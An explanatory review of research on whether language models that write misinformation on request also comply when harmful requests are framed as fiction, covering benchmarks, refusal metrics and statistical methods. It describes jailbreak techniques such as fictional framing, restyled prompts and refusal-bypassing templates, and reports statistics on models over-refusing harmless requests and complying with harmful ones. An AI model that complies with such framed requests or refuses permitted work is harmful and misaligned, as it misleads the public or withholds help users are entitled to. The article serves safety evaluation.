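# Do language models that fail on misinformation also fail on fictional framing? Correlated refusal failures and their causes

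## What misinformation requests and fictional framing are, and what a common cause would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to a prompt. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, harassment and many other harms, but the training works unevenly. A model may refuse every question about explosives and still write a false news report for anyone who asks. It may also refuse a direct request but grant the same request when it is framed as a scene in a novel.

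"Refusal weakness" here means a model's tendency to comply with requests it should decline under the test's rules. If a model that writes misinformation on request is also likely to comply when a request it should decline is framed as fiction, then testing for one weakness provides evidence about the other, and one fix might address both. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, an evaluator has to test for each separately.

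### How models come to refuse, and how testers score it

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model does not consistently refuse requests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers then teach it to refuse through instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good answers) and preference optimisation (training towards the answers that raters prefer). *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's version in more detail. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category with a written specification of what an output may contain. The developers show a reasoning model the prompt and the specification, record its reasoning and answer, and discard unsafe answers. They then train the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the specification. Reinforcement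 learning follows, in which the model tries out responses and is rewarded for good ones. In the older method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

Yuan and colleagues think the older training method is brittle because it teaches a model to react to the intent a prompt displays. They gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts asking for the same technical details about a pyrotechnic device. The model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Their replacement method, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is.

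To measure refusal, a tester sends a model a set of harmful prompts and has a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) label each response safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of responses labeled unsafe. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), for example, has three language models label every response, uses the majority label and sends uncertain cases to people. The label should depend on what the response provides. Xie and colleagues count a response as compliance if it contains substantial help, even when it opens with an apology, and as refusal if it opens with "Sure" and then provides nothing. Their best small judges score about 81 for agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, while a search for stock refusal phrases scores 37.

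The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines. It can't be calculated from the attack success rate alone, because a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a correlation between refusal rate and attack success rate of −0.84 in English and −0.97 in Nigerian Pidgin, but only −0.41 in Yoruba. When asked for harmful instructions in Yoruba, six models refused 12% of the time and gave harmful answers 12% of the time. Mostly they did neither, because they had trouble understanding the request. A model that does understand can also give an answer too general to be harmful, which is why *OR-Bench* (2024) calls refusal "a false binary". That benchmark measures the opposite error, over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

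### A subject and a form

Misinformation is a category of harm. A misinformation request asks the model to write false or misleading claims that readers are meant to take as true. Fictional framing is a way of presenting a request as part of a story, scene or role without changing its goal. A single request can therefore ask for misinformation and use a fictional frame.

Existing benchmarks separate a request's subject from its form. Xie and colleagues sort their prompts into 44 topics, including fake news, conspiracy theories and false common knowledge, and separately apply 20 rewordings, one of which is role play. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, labels each item by both subject and form. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited a version with 398 items, 65 of which concern misinformation. Across the whole set, 199 items are direct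 requests and 99 embed the request in a longer scenario, which need not be fictional.

The table crosses subject with form. The failure rates are invented, for two imaginary models.

| | Direct request | Fictional framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Misinformation** | A news article stating, falsely, that a town has cancelled its election. Model A fails 40% of the time, model B 5% | A story in which a reporter files that same article, printed in full. Model A 45%, model B 45% |
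| **Another harm (fraud)** | An email whose sender poses as a bank to collect passwords. Model A 5%, model B 5% | A scene in which a con artist composes that same email, printed in full. Model A 10%, model B 40% |

Model A often fails on misinformation requests, and fictional framing barely changes its failure rate. Model B usually refuses plain requests but often complies when they are framed as fiction, whatever the subject. Both fail on 45% of the fictional misinformation requests, so a tester who used only those would rank the models equal and miss the difference.

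Fictional misinformation requests can also make the scores for two unrelated weaknesses correlate. Suppose the tester averages the top row to get a misinformation score and the right-hand column to get a fiction score. The fictional misinformation requests count towards both averages, so the scores will tend to rise and fall together. A fairer comparison is between direct misinformation and fictional fraud, which share neither subject nor form. In the invented figures, the model with the higher rate on one has the lower rate on the other (40% and 10% for model A, 5% and 40% for model B). If the two weaknesses had a common cause, meaning one property of a model or its training that produces both, these two rates should tend to rise together across many models.

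Fiction can also be hard to separate from misinformation. A novel whose hero believes a hoax misleads nobody. The story about the reporter belongs in the misinformation row only because someone could copy the article from it and post it as news. Judges will probably disagree more often about requests like this than about the others in the table.

### Three things called misinformation failure

A model can write a falsehood because someone asked for it. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) measure how often this happens. They collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false, turned them into 440 requests for articles, and translated the requests into eight languages. Native speakers judged whether each response complied or refused, agreeing 97% of the time on a trial sample. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote 68% of the false articles about the United States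 when asked in English, and more than 97% of the articles about any region when asked in Nepali.

A model can also endorse a false claim that a user already believes, which researchers usually discuss as sycophancy, or it can get a fact wrong when answering an honest question. Neither is refusal weakness, and declining to answer an honest question would itself be a failure. A benchmark score that combines these behaviours with refusal does not measure refusal alone. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which compares 134 models on eight benchmarks, raises this problem for its own method, a statistical model that estimates each test-taker's ability together with the difficulty of each item. If an item about harm also rewarded truthfulness, the method would blend two abilities into one score.

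A model can refuse an article for being false only if it has some indication that the claim is false. Khan and colleagues took their claims from 2025 and tested Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, so the training data probably included few of the fact-checks. When they added a step that retrieved evidence and checked the claim, the rate of false articles fell by up to 53%. Some of the apparent willingness to mislead may therefore be a lack of information, which has no obvious counterpart when a request for a phishing email is set in a story.

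### Two kinds of correlation

"Correlated failure" can mean that models weak on one category of request are also weak on another, or that different models fail most on the same categories. Either can hold without the other. For example, a strict model might fail on 2% of misinformation requests and 4% of fraud requests, while a lax one fails on 40% and 30%. The lax model is worse in both categories, but it fails more often on misinformation, while the strict model fails more often on fraud. Three other models might fail on misinformation 30%, 35% and 40% of the time, and on fraud 8%, 5% and 8%. All three fail more often on misinformation, but the correlation between their misinformation and fraud rates is exactly zero.

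Both kinds appear in one dataset from Zhang, Patel and colleagues' *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). They tested 61 configurations, each a model at a particular sampling setting, on prompts from 18 harm categories. A configuration that failed often in one category tended to fail often in the others. The ranking of categories from hard to easy was only moderately consistent across configurations, with an agreement score of 0.465 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

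To find out whether misinformation and fictional framing fail together, we need the correlation across models. Zhang and colleagues take the one they found as a sign that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence, since several quite different causes would produce it. Stewart and colleagues adopt a stricter standard, under which a score measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the score. If a single tendency to refuse caused every HarmBench result, two models with the same level of it should do equally well on any given item, regardless of who built them. A single dimension did not account for the results across their 81 models.

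### Five explanations for a correlation

At least five causes could make weakness on misinformation and weakness under fictional framing appear together, and more than one can operate at once. Each implies a testable prediction.

One possible common cause is a shared refusal mechanism, a single process inside the model that produces refusals whatever the subject or form of the request. If so, weakening this process in a single model should raise failures on both direct misinformation and fictional fraud. *HARC* (2026) locates two directions in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, one associated with recognising harm and one with refusing, and finds that they diverge in some layers. A model might therefore use the same refusal process for every request and still fail to refuse a request for a false article and one for a fictional crime for separate reasons, because it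 has to recognise each as harmful first.

*General refusal strictness.* Some models may simply refuse more of everything, the harmful and the harmless alike. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate this readiness from real discernment with two formulas from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

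d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe and 16% of safe requests has a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 0. A model that refuses 98% of unsafe and 50% of safe requests has almost the same d′ but a c of about −1. This stricter model would look better on both misinformation and fiction without being better at spotting harm. The 13 models in the study differed widely on both measures, though the three proprietary ones answered only about 30 requests each.

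If strictness explains the correlation, models that resist both misinformation requests and fictional framing should also over-refuse, but the evidence for this conflicts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their rates of over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. One of them, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. In the audit, a model can score as safe by answering a harmful prompt harmlessly instead of refusing. Several of the audited models also complied so rarely that there was little variation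 to correlate. Still, if strictness alone explained the correlation, the audit should show a clear negative correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and it doesn't.

*Shared gaps in training.* Safety training may rely too heavily on blunt requests, so that models don't learn to refuse a politely worded request for a false article or a crime placed inside a story. When Galisai and colleagues kept the harmful goal of each prompt fixed and changed its style, the attack success rate rose from 3.84% to about 55%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that such gaps might arise because stock refusal phrases in the training data encourage models to rely on superficial cues. However, the paper documents over-refusal, and it is a further inference that the same cues let harmful requests through. If gaps in training are the common cause, models trained on the same safety data should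 share the same weaknesses even when their sizes and architectures differ. Al Hasan and Biswas find that refusal behaviour varies less within model families than between them, but with so few generations per family the difference is not statistically significant. Models in a family also usually share their developer's rules as well as its data, so the rules could also explain the similarity.

Permissive rules could cause both kinds of failure. A test may count as failure something the developer allows, and a developer that is lenient about persuasive writing may also be lenient about fiction. If so, failure rates should follow the written rules and change when they do. Xie and colleagues saw something like this with sexual content. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult topics, which OpenAI's published rules permitted, and refused every request for erotica, which the rules did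 not permit.

*Scoring artefacts.* The correlation may come from the measurement. A judge that is lenient towards one model's style will be lenient on both kinds of request, and a model too weak to write a coherent article or scene will look safe on both, since testers usually count nonsense as refusal. If so, the correlation should shrink when testers use independent judges for the two kinds of request and exclude incoherent answers. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges from different model families agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance, which is the measure used to calculate any correlation between refusal weaknesses.

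## Correlations between safety scores across many models

A researcher who scores many models on 18 categories of harmful request can calculate 153 correlations, one for each pair of categories. The researcher can't tell from the correlations alone whether one underlying tendency or several produced them. Researchers therefore summarize them with factor analysis, item response theory, or both.

### Factor analysis

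Factor analysis explains the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved factors. Each score has a loading on each factor, usually between −1 and 1, which measures how closely the score follows that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between any two scores should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose the fraud score has a loading of 0.9, the weapons score 0.8 and the misinformation score 0.5. Fraud and weapons should then correlate at 0.72, fraud and misinformation at 0.45, and weapons and misinformation at 0.40. If the observed correlations are far from these, one factor isn't enough to explain them.

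Researchers often decide how many factors they need by looking at the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one independent direction, with each score contributing 1 to the total. Three scores that all correlate at 0.8 have eigenvalues of 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first is 87% of the total of 3 and 13 times the second. Three uncorrelated scores would have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1.

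When there are many scores, the ratio can be high even if the correlations are not. For example, if every pair of eighteen scores correlates at 0.26, the ratio is above 7. The ratio also doesn't show which of the possible causes produced the correlations.

### The item response model

A failure rate depends on the model and also on how hard the prompts were. Item response theory estimates the two separately. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

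P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its tendency to respond safely. The prompt's difficulty is b, and its discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

On a prompt with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1, a model with θ = 1 responds safely with probability 0.73, and a model with θ = −1 does so with probability 0.27. If the discrimination rises to 2, the gap widens, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the difficulty also rises to 2, the probabilities fall to 0.12 and about 0.002.

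If each model has a single θ and all discriminations are above zero, the model with the higher θ is safer on every prompt. So a single θ can't describe the two imaginary models in the table above, where model A did worse on direct misinformation and model B did worse on fictional fraud. Describing them takes two or more abilities for each model, and each prompt needs a separate discrimination for each ability. Asking whether misinformation and fictional framing share a cause therefore partly means asking how many abilities are needed to fit the data.

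Ability estimates also help when nearly every model passes. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Raw pass rates in such a narrow range would correlate poorly with anything else. The fitted abilities ranked the models almost exactly as their pass rates did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. That doesn't show that each benchmark has a single dimension, because any estimate of overall ability will follow the overall pass rate. Spagliardi and colleagues assume that safety benchmarks target different harms rather than one shared competence.

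### Many categories in one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues applied factor analysis to MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. They collected ten responses to every prompt from each of their 61 configurations, about 1.9 million responses in all, and used GPT-5.2 as the judge. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the minimum ratio of 3 they had set for treating the data as one-dimensional.

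On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. The ratio may be lower because they collected one response per prompt there instead of ten, not because XSafety has more dimensions. When they simulated data with exactly one factor, the largest component captured 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten.

Another possible reason for the drop is that XSafety's 14 categories mix subjects with at least one form of attack, goal hijacking, in which a prompt tries to replace the model's task with a different one. If subject and form produce separate weaknesses, a benchmark that mixes them should look less one-dimensional. XSafety does, but noise could have produced the same result.

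One of MultiJail's 18 categories is "conspiracy theories and misinformation". Zhang and colleagues describe the correlations between categories as high, but a ratio for all 18 is weak evidence about any one of them. The ratio would still be 9 if 17 categories all correlated with each other at 0.5 and the eighteenth were unrelated to the rest. The configurations also responded safely to 93.4% of the misinformation prompts on average, which leaves few failures to compare with those in other categories. None of the 18 categories is a framing, so the result isn't direct evidence about fictional framing.

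One developer's models may account for much of the first factor. The attack success rates of the Claude, GPT and DeepSeek configurations were between 2.3% and 6.6%, and Gemini's reached 11.8%. Those of xAI's Grok reached 28.1%, and its eight configurations without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe answers to English prompts 35.4% of the time. A cluster like that can create correlations by itself. Suppose 53 configurations fail about 4% of the time in every category and eight fail about 24% of the time. Within each group, the rates vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and are unrelated between categories. Any two categories will still correlate at about 0.84 across the 61 configurations. That correlation would reflect a real weakness of the eight configurations in every category, but it would not show that the other 53 have strengths and weaknesses that move together. Repeating the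 factor analysis without Grok would show how much of the first factor depends on it.

Stewart and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about HarmBench. They fitted item response models to 80% of the responses, predicted the rest, and measured the error by log-loss, which is lower when the predictions give the actual responses a higher probability. The two-parameter model with one ability scored 0.470, equivalent to a typical probability of about 62% for the actual responses. Their best model with one ability, which added a minimum pass probability for each item, scored 0.322 (about 72%). A model with three abilities, one each for direct, contextual and copyright requests, scored 0.258 (about 77%). A model with seven abilities, one for each harm category, including misinformation, scored 0.255.

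One ability is too few for HarmBench, at least for these 81 language models, but it's less clear that the extra abilities separate misinformation from other harms. Both of the better statistical models give the 100 copyright items a separate ability. A language model passes those items by not reproducing protected text, and whether it can reproduce the text depends partly on what it has memorised. Copyright could therefore account for a good part of the improvement, though we can't tell how much from the log-loss figures. Sorting the items by harm category, which gives seven abilities, predicts responses hardly any better than sorting them by type of request. If a language model's weaknesses mainly followed the subject of the request, the seven-ability model should have had a larger advantage.

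The same study compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11. Models with equal overall refusal ability still differed by developer on a few items. Most of these differences disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched the models on their ability for the relevant type of request or harm category. This would happen if the two developers' models had different strengths, which an overall score doesn't show, but 32 models are too few to rule out other differences between the developers.

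### Eight benchmarks together

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is a much larger study, with 192 models and eight benchmarks. The researchers first fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model eight ability scores. They then ran a factor analysis on those scores, using only the 134 models with a complete set.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The one-factor model fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.32, and only values below 0.06 count as close fit. The CFI, a second index of fit, should exceed 0.95. It was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. But one version of the standard check against random data supports two factors, as does one criterion in a separate fit to the individual items. The paper's safe conclusion is that there are at least two factors, though it uses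 three to describe the results.

The table shows how the benchmarks grouped, with the study's name for each factor. AHB is Galisai and colleagues' benchmark of restyled harmful requests.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refuses harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refuses harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
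| AHB | Refuses restyled harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answers harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Answers questions truthfully | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refuses harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refuses harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
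| Health-ORSC | Handles health requests whose harm depends on context | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

The most useful result for misinformation and fiction is in the first group. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and AHB loads on the same factor. Models that refuse plainly worded harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse restyled ones, even though restyling makes the task harder for every model. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both include misinformation among many other subjects, but the study has no separate misinformation score, and AHB's restyling isn't limited to fiction. The link is therefore between mixed sets of plain and restyled requests. The same data could support a narrower comparison between HarmBench's misinformation items and AHB's restyled ones, because 134 models have responses to both.

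The truthfulness factor doesn't show whether models that fail on misinformation also fail on fictional framing. TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks behind it, asks honest questions that people often answer with a common misconception, and a model scores well by giving the true answer. A model could answer all 817 questions correctly and still write any false article a user requested, and its knowledge of the facts might even help. The truthfulness factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, but this doesn't mean that models which resist restyled requests are worse at refusing to write misinformation.

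The scoring may also contribute to the negative correlation. The judge compares each answer with reference answers, so a cautious model that hedges or declines could score lower because its answers don't resemble the references. The judge is also unstable. When the researchers collected responses from the same model twice, the TruthfulQA label changed on a median of 25% of items, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes some of that noise.

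A larger problem for the three factors is that they match the type of judge exactly. As the table shows, a language model scored every benchmark in the refusal strictness group, a search for set phrases scored both benchmarks in the contextual harm group, and smaller specialised models scored the remaining two. AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench all test refusal of harmful requests, yet each ended up in a different group. Their prompts differ, so they may well measure different things, but the scoring could also explain part of the separation between the factors. According to the study, the factor names are summaries of loadings and not validated attributes.

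This helps to explain why the two analyses disagree about the number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues compared subjects within one benchmark, using one set of languages and one judge, and every score measured safe responses to harmful prompts. Any quirk of that judge would affect all 18 categories and make their scores more correlated, which favours a single dimension. The eight-benchmark analysis included over-refusal and truthfulness, which wouldn't be expected to follow refusal, and it used different judges, which weakens correlations between scores. The choice of statistical threshold seems to matter little, because the second factor in the eight-benchmark data adds 22 percentage points to the first factor's 47, a ratio of roughly 2, so those data would probably have failed Zhang and colleagues' test too.

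The two results are compatible. Refusal of harmful requests may be close to a single tendency that applies across subjects, while "safety" in the broad sense, which includes truthfulness and answering harmless questions, involves several tendencies.

### How much of the correlation is strictness?

If some models are stricter in general, they should refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. *OR-Bench* provided early evidence of this in 2024. It tested 32 models from eight families on 600 toxic prompts and about 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones. The two refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89. Successive versions of GPT-3.5-turbo show the same trade-off. The first refused 57% of the harmless prompts and the last refused 13%, but the last also refused only 62% of the toxic ones.

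The researchers kept only the harmless prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused. This exaggerates those models' over-refusal, as the paper acknowledges for Claude.

Over-refusal rates were also correlated across subjects. Claude 2.1 refused at least 99% of the harmless prompts in all ten categories, while GPT-4o refused no more than 13% in any of them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for harmful prompts, but these prompts contained no harm to recognise. A general readiness to refuse can evidently make scores correlate across subjects without any ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

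Besides reporting correlations, *OR-Bench* tested four models with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) telling them to be helpful and safe. All four then refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5-turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the toxic prompts and about 55 points more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. A developer can therefore change a model's strictness with a few sentences, and a set of models that differed only in such instructions would show strong correlations between harm categories. But refusals rose more for toxic prompts in Mistral Large and more for harmless prompts in GPT-3.5-turbo, which suggests that models differ in more than strictness.

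More recent models show a similar trade-off. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between ability on OR-Bench-Hard and abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A high score on OR-Bench-Hard means answering harmless requests, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

These figures allow a rough test of whether strictness is the whole story. The partial correlation between two scores is the correlation that remains after removing what each shares with a third. For HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, with OR-Bench-Hard as the third, it is

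(0.89 − 0.77 × 0.67) / √((1 − 0.77²)(1 − 0.67²)) ≈ 0.79

If strictness explained the whole correlation and OR-Bench-Hard measured it perfectly, the result would be about zero instead of 0.79. The measure is imperfect, so some of the 0.79 still reflects strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also contain similar requests, which would keep their scores correlated whatever the cause. Even so, two models that over-refuse equally often can differ a good deal in how they handle harmful requests, and those differences carry over from one benchmark to the other. The results for AdvBench and Health-ORSC are consistent with this, since high scores on them don't come with the same increase in over-refusal.

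If models that fail on misinformation also tend to fail under fictional framing, the correlation might only reflect how readily each model refuses requests in general. It would need the same adjustment for over-refusal before it counted as evidence of anything more.

### Related models and noisy scores

Standard statistics treat each model as an independent case, but many of these models are near-copies. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations come from 16 base models, each at up to four sampling settings. Two configurations of the same model differed in estimated ability by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for configurations of different models, even when their overall attack success rates were within a percentage point of each other. In effect, the study has about 16 cases, from five developers.

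An observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.74 with 61 independent cases, but about 0.15 to 0.84 with 16. Zhang and colleagues repeated their item response analysis with one configuration per base model, and the ranking of models hardly changed. That check supports their ability estimates but does not establish the number of dimensions.

The larger study has a milder version of the problem. Seven developers supplied 122 of its 192 models, and Alibaba alone supplied 36. Several models from other companies, including NVIDIA and Nous Research, are modified versions of Meta's Llama. If a developer's safety data or rules make all its models weak on both misinformation and fiction, a correlation across models will count that one decision many times.

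Noise works in the other direction and hides correlations that exist. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models, as opposed to chance in the sampling of responses, the choice of prompts or the judge's labels. When the errors in two scores are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

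If weakness on misinformation and weakness under fictional framing have a true correlation of 0.9, and a tester measures them with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be 0.9 × √0.42, or about 0.58. The tester might conclude that the two weaknesses share only about a third of their variance (0.58 squared), when they actually share 81%. At these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would be observed as only about 0.65.

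A low correlation is therefore poor evidence of separate causes unless the tester also reports how reliable the scores are. A score based on a few dozen misinformation prompts with one response each could easily have a reliability in this range. However, the formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. Shared errors, such as a judge's leniency towards one model's style, raise the observed correlation.

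Small samples can also produce strong correlations by chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on benchmarks for agents, which are systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model completes, and R-Judge tests whether the model can judge if records of an agent's past behaviour are safe. Across the first seven models, safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge had a rank correlation of −0.64. This looked like the familiar trade-off in which models that avoid harm also see harm where there is none. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven models from the 18, and a quarter of these sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Removing a single developer's models from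 the full set gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and the standard comparison with random data supported no factors at all, so the study did not infer a common safety factor. But 18 models are too few to rule one out, and the benchmarks weren't designed to measure the same behaviour. The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came out safest of the 18 on AgentHarm and worst at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the harmful task gets done, whether or not the model refuses, so a model too weak to finish the task looks safe.

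Wang and colleagues did, however, find agreement between AgentHarm and a separate set of 50 forbidden prompts, which they put to the models inside three templates designed to get around refusals. More knowledgeable models might do better or worse on both tests for reasons unrelated to refusal, so the researchers adjusted for performance on two knowledge benchmarks. After this adjustment, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled whole developers instead of single models. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, one through multi-step tasks and the other through disguised questions, so this is some evidence that the same models tend to comply when the form of a request changes.

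## How models differ by harm category, and where misinformation stands

A correlation across models doesn't show how often they fail in each category. Published failure rates for misinformation range from about 3% to nearly 100%, and much of that gap seems to come from differences in what the prompts ask for.

### Questions about false claims

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models on ten written policies in May and June 2025. The models did best on misinformation, responding safely to an average of 95.7% of prompts, compared with 84.6% for illegal activities, 60.0% for sexually explicit content and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Twelve models had perfect scores on misinformation. Cohere's Command R had the lowest overall score, 52.4%, but scored 90.9% on misinformation.

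The prompts probably explain much of this. Contreras had an AI system write 25 prompts from the text of each policy. In the misinformation examples, someone has heard a claim, such as that vaccines cause autism, and asks whether it's true. A model does well by explaining that the claim is false, and it isn't asked to deceive anyone. Across all ten domains, Contreras counted only 85 refusals to respond among 5,000 responses, although the average safety score was 73.2%. Unless that count covers only blank or blocked replies, most of the safe responses were answers of some kind.

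Like TruthfulQA, the misinformation prompts are closer to a test of whether chatbots repeat false claims than a test of whether they refuse requests. Testing for repeated false claims is useful because many people ask chatbots about rumours.

Contreras's test covers fabrication under privacy and impersonation rather than misinformation. The policy for that domain forbids content falsely attributed to real people, and models did worst there, with a top score of 45.5%. The domain also covers personal data, and there are no separate results for each, so we can't attribute all of the failures to fabrication. Contreras suggests that developers may regard impersonation of public figures as creative or satirical writing. If so, some of these failures resemble failures under fictional framing, and the misinformation score does not include them.

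The scores are also coarse. Contreras dropped three misinformation prompts because the automated scoring of them was inconsistent. With 22 left, each failure lowers a model's score by about 4.5 points, and a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate as high as about 15% (the upper limit of the 95% interval). Since 12 models tie for first place, the test can barely rank models on misinformation.

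*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) tested models in longer conversations of up to seven turns. A second language model played a user with one of 32 personalities, starting from a seed question and continuing to press the tested model. A conversation counted as defective if at least one turn was harmful. Across seven models, the defect rate was 3.0% for misinformation, 3.9% for violence and 14.1% for sexual content. Each figure comes from 2,100 conversations, which is enough to show clearly that sexual content had the highest rate, but not enough to separate misinformation from violence.

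Jindal and colleagues' sample seed for misinformation is again a question, asking whether baking soda shrinks tumours. The simulated user was given the policy and tried to get the tested model to violate it, so in later turns it may have asked for more than an opinion. Across the three harms, 5.7% of conversations had defects when the limit was five turns, and 7.9% when it was seven. Models acting as general chatbots had defect rates of 4.3% on misinformation and 23.6% on sexual content, while the same models acting as financial assistants had rates of 1.7% and 7.4%. Jindal and colleagues warn that their comparisons between harms depend heavily on how the policies define each harm.

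The 93.4% safe rate for misinformation prompts in the multilingual set MultiJail looks similar, but the scoring may have been generous. The policy that Zhang and colleagues gave their judge lists many harms, including drugs, hacking, fraud and extremist propaganda, but does not mention misinformation. The two lowest scores on its scale are for actionable guidance. A false news story gives the reader no steps to follow, so the judge could reasonably rate it safe.

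### Requests to write the false claim

Models do far worse when users ask them to write falsehoods. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o complied with 77% of requests for false articles about Cameroon in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. They also cite an earlier audit in which models complied with 86% of 109 prompts for health misinformation.

To cover more countries, Khan and colleagues turned their fact-checked claims into templates and filled in people, cities and institutions from 195 countries. This gave 83,660 prompts in each of eight languages. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed that only two of the resulting claims could be true. In English, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 65.6% of the requested articles about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. It tended to comply more often for countries with a lower Human Development Index, with a correlation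 of about −0.35 in English. The relationship was not statistically significant in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu. Llama-3.3-70B also served as the judge here, and its labels matched human ones about 90% of the time.

The target of a claim affected compliance more than the country did. In English, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 40.7% of the false articles requested about public figures and 57.5% of those about political figures, but 77.4% of those about countries and 87.5% of those about religious groups. The gap was similar in French. In Farsi, the rates for all target types were within seven percentage points of each other.

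The results for public figures may mean that the model's training covers defamation better than falsehood in general. Results from Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier that screens prompts before a chat model answers them, offer some support for this. The first two versions flagged 4.2% and 6.1% of the English prompts as unsafe, and the third flagged 42.6%. Khan and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a new defamation category. A false claim about the number of full-time jobs under President Biden does not defame a specific person, and it fits none of the classifier's categories well. Another possible explanation for the public-figure results is that many of the names came from a large public database, and a model may decline a prompt because it has no record of the person doing what the prompt describes.

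Llama-3.3-70B is somewhat less likely to write an article about a claim if the claim is false. When Khan and colleagues asked it for articles about 400 true claims, it wrote nearly all of them, but it also wrote most of the articles they requested about false claims. Newer models may refuse much more often.

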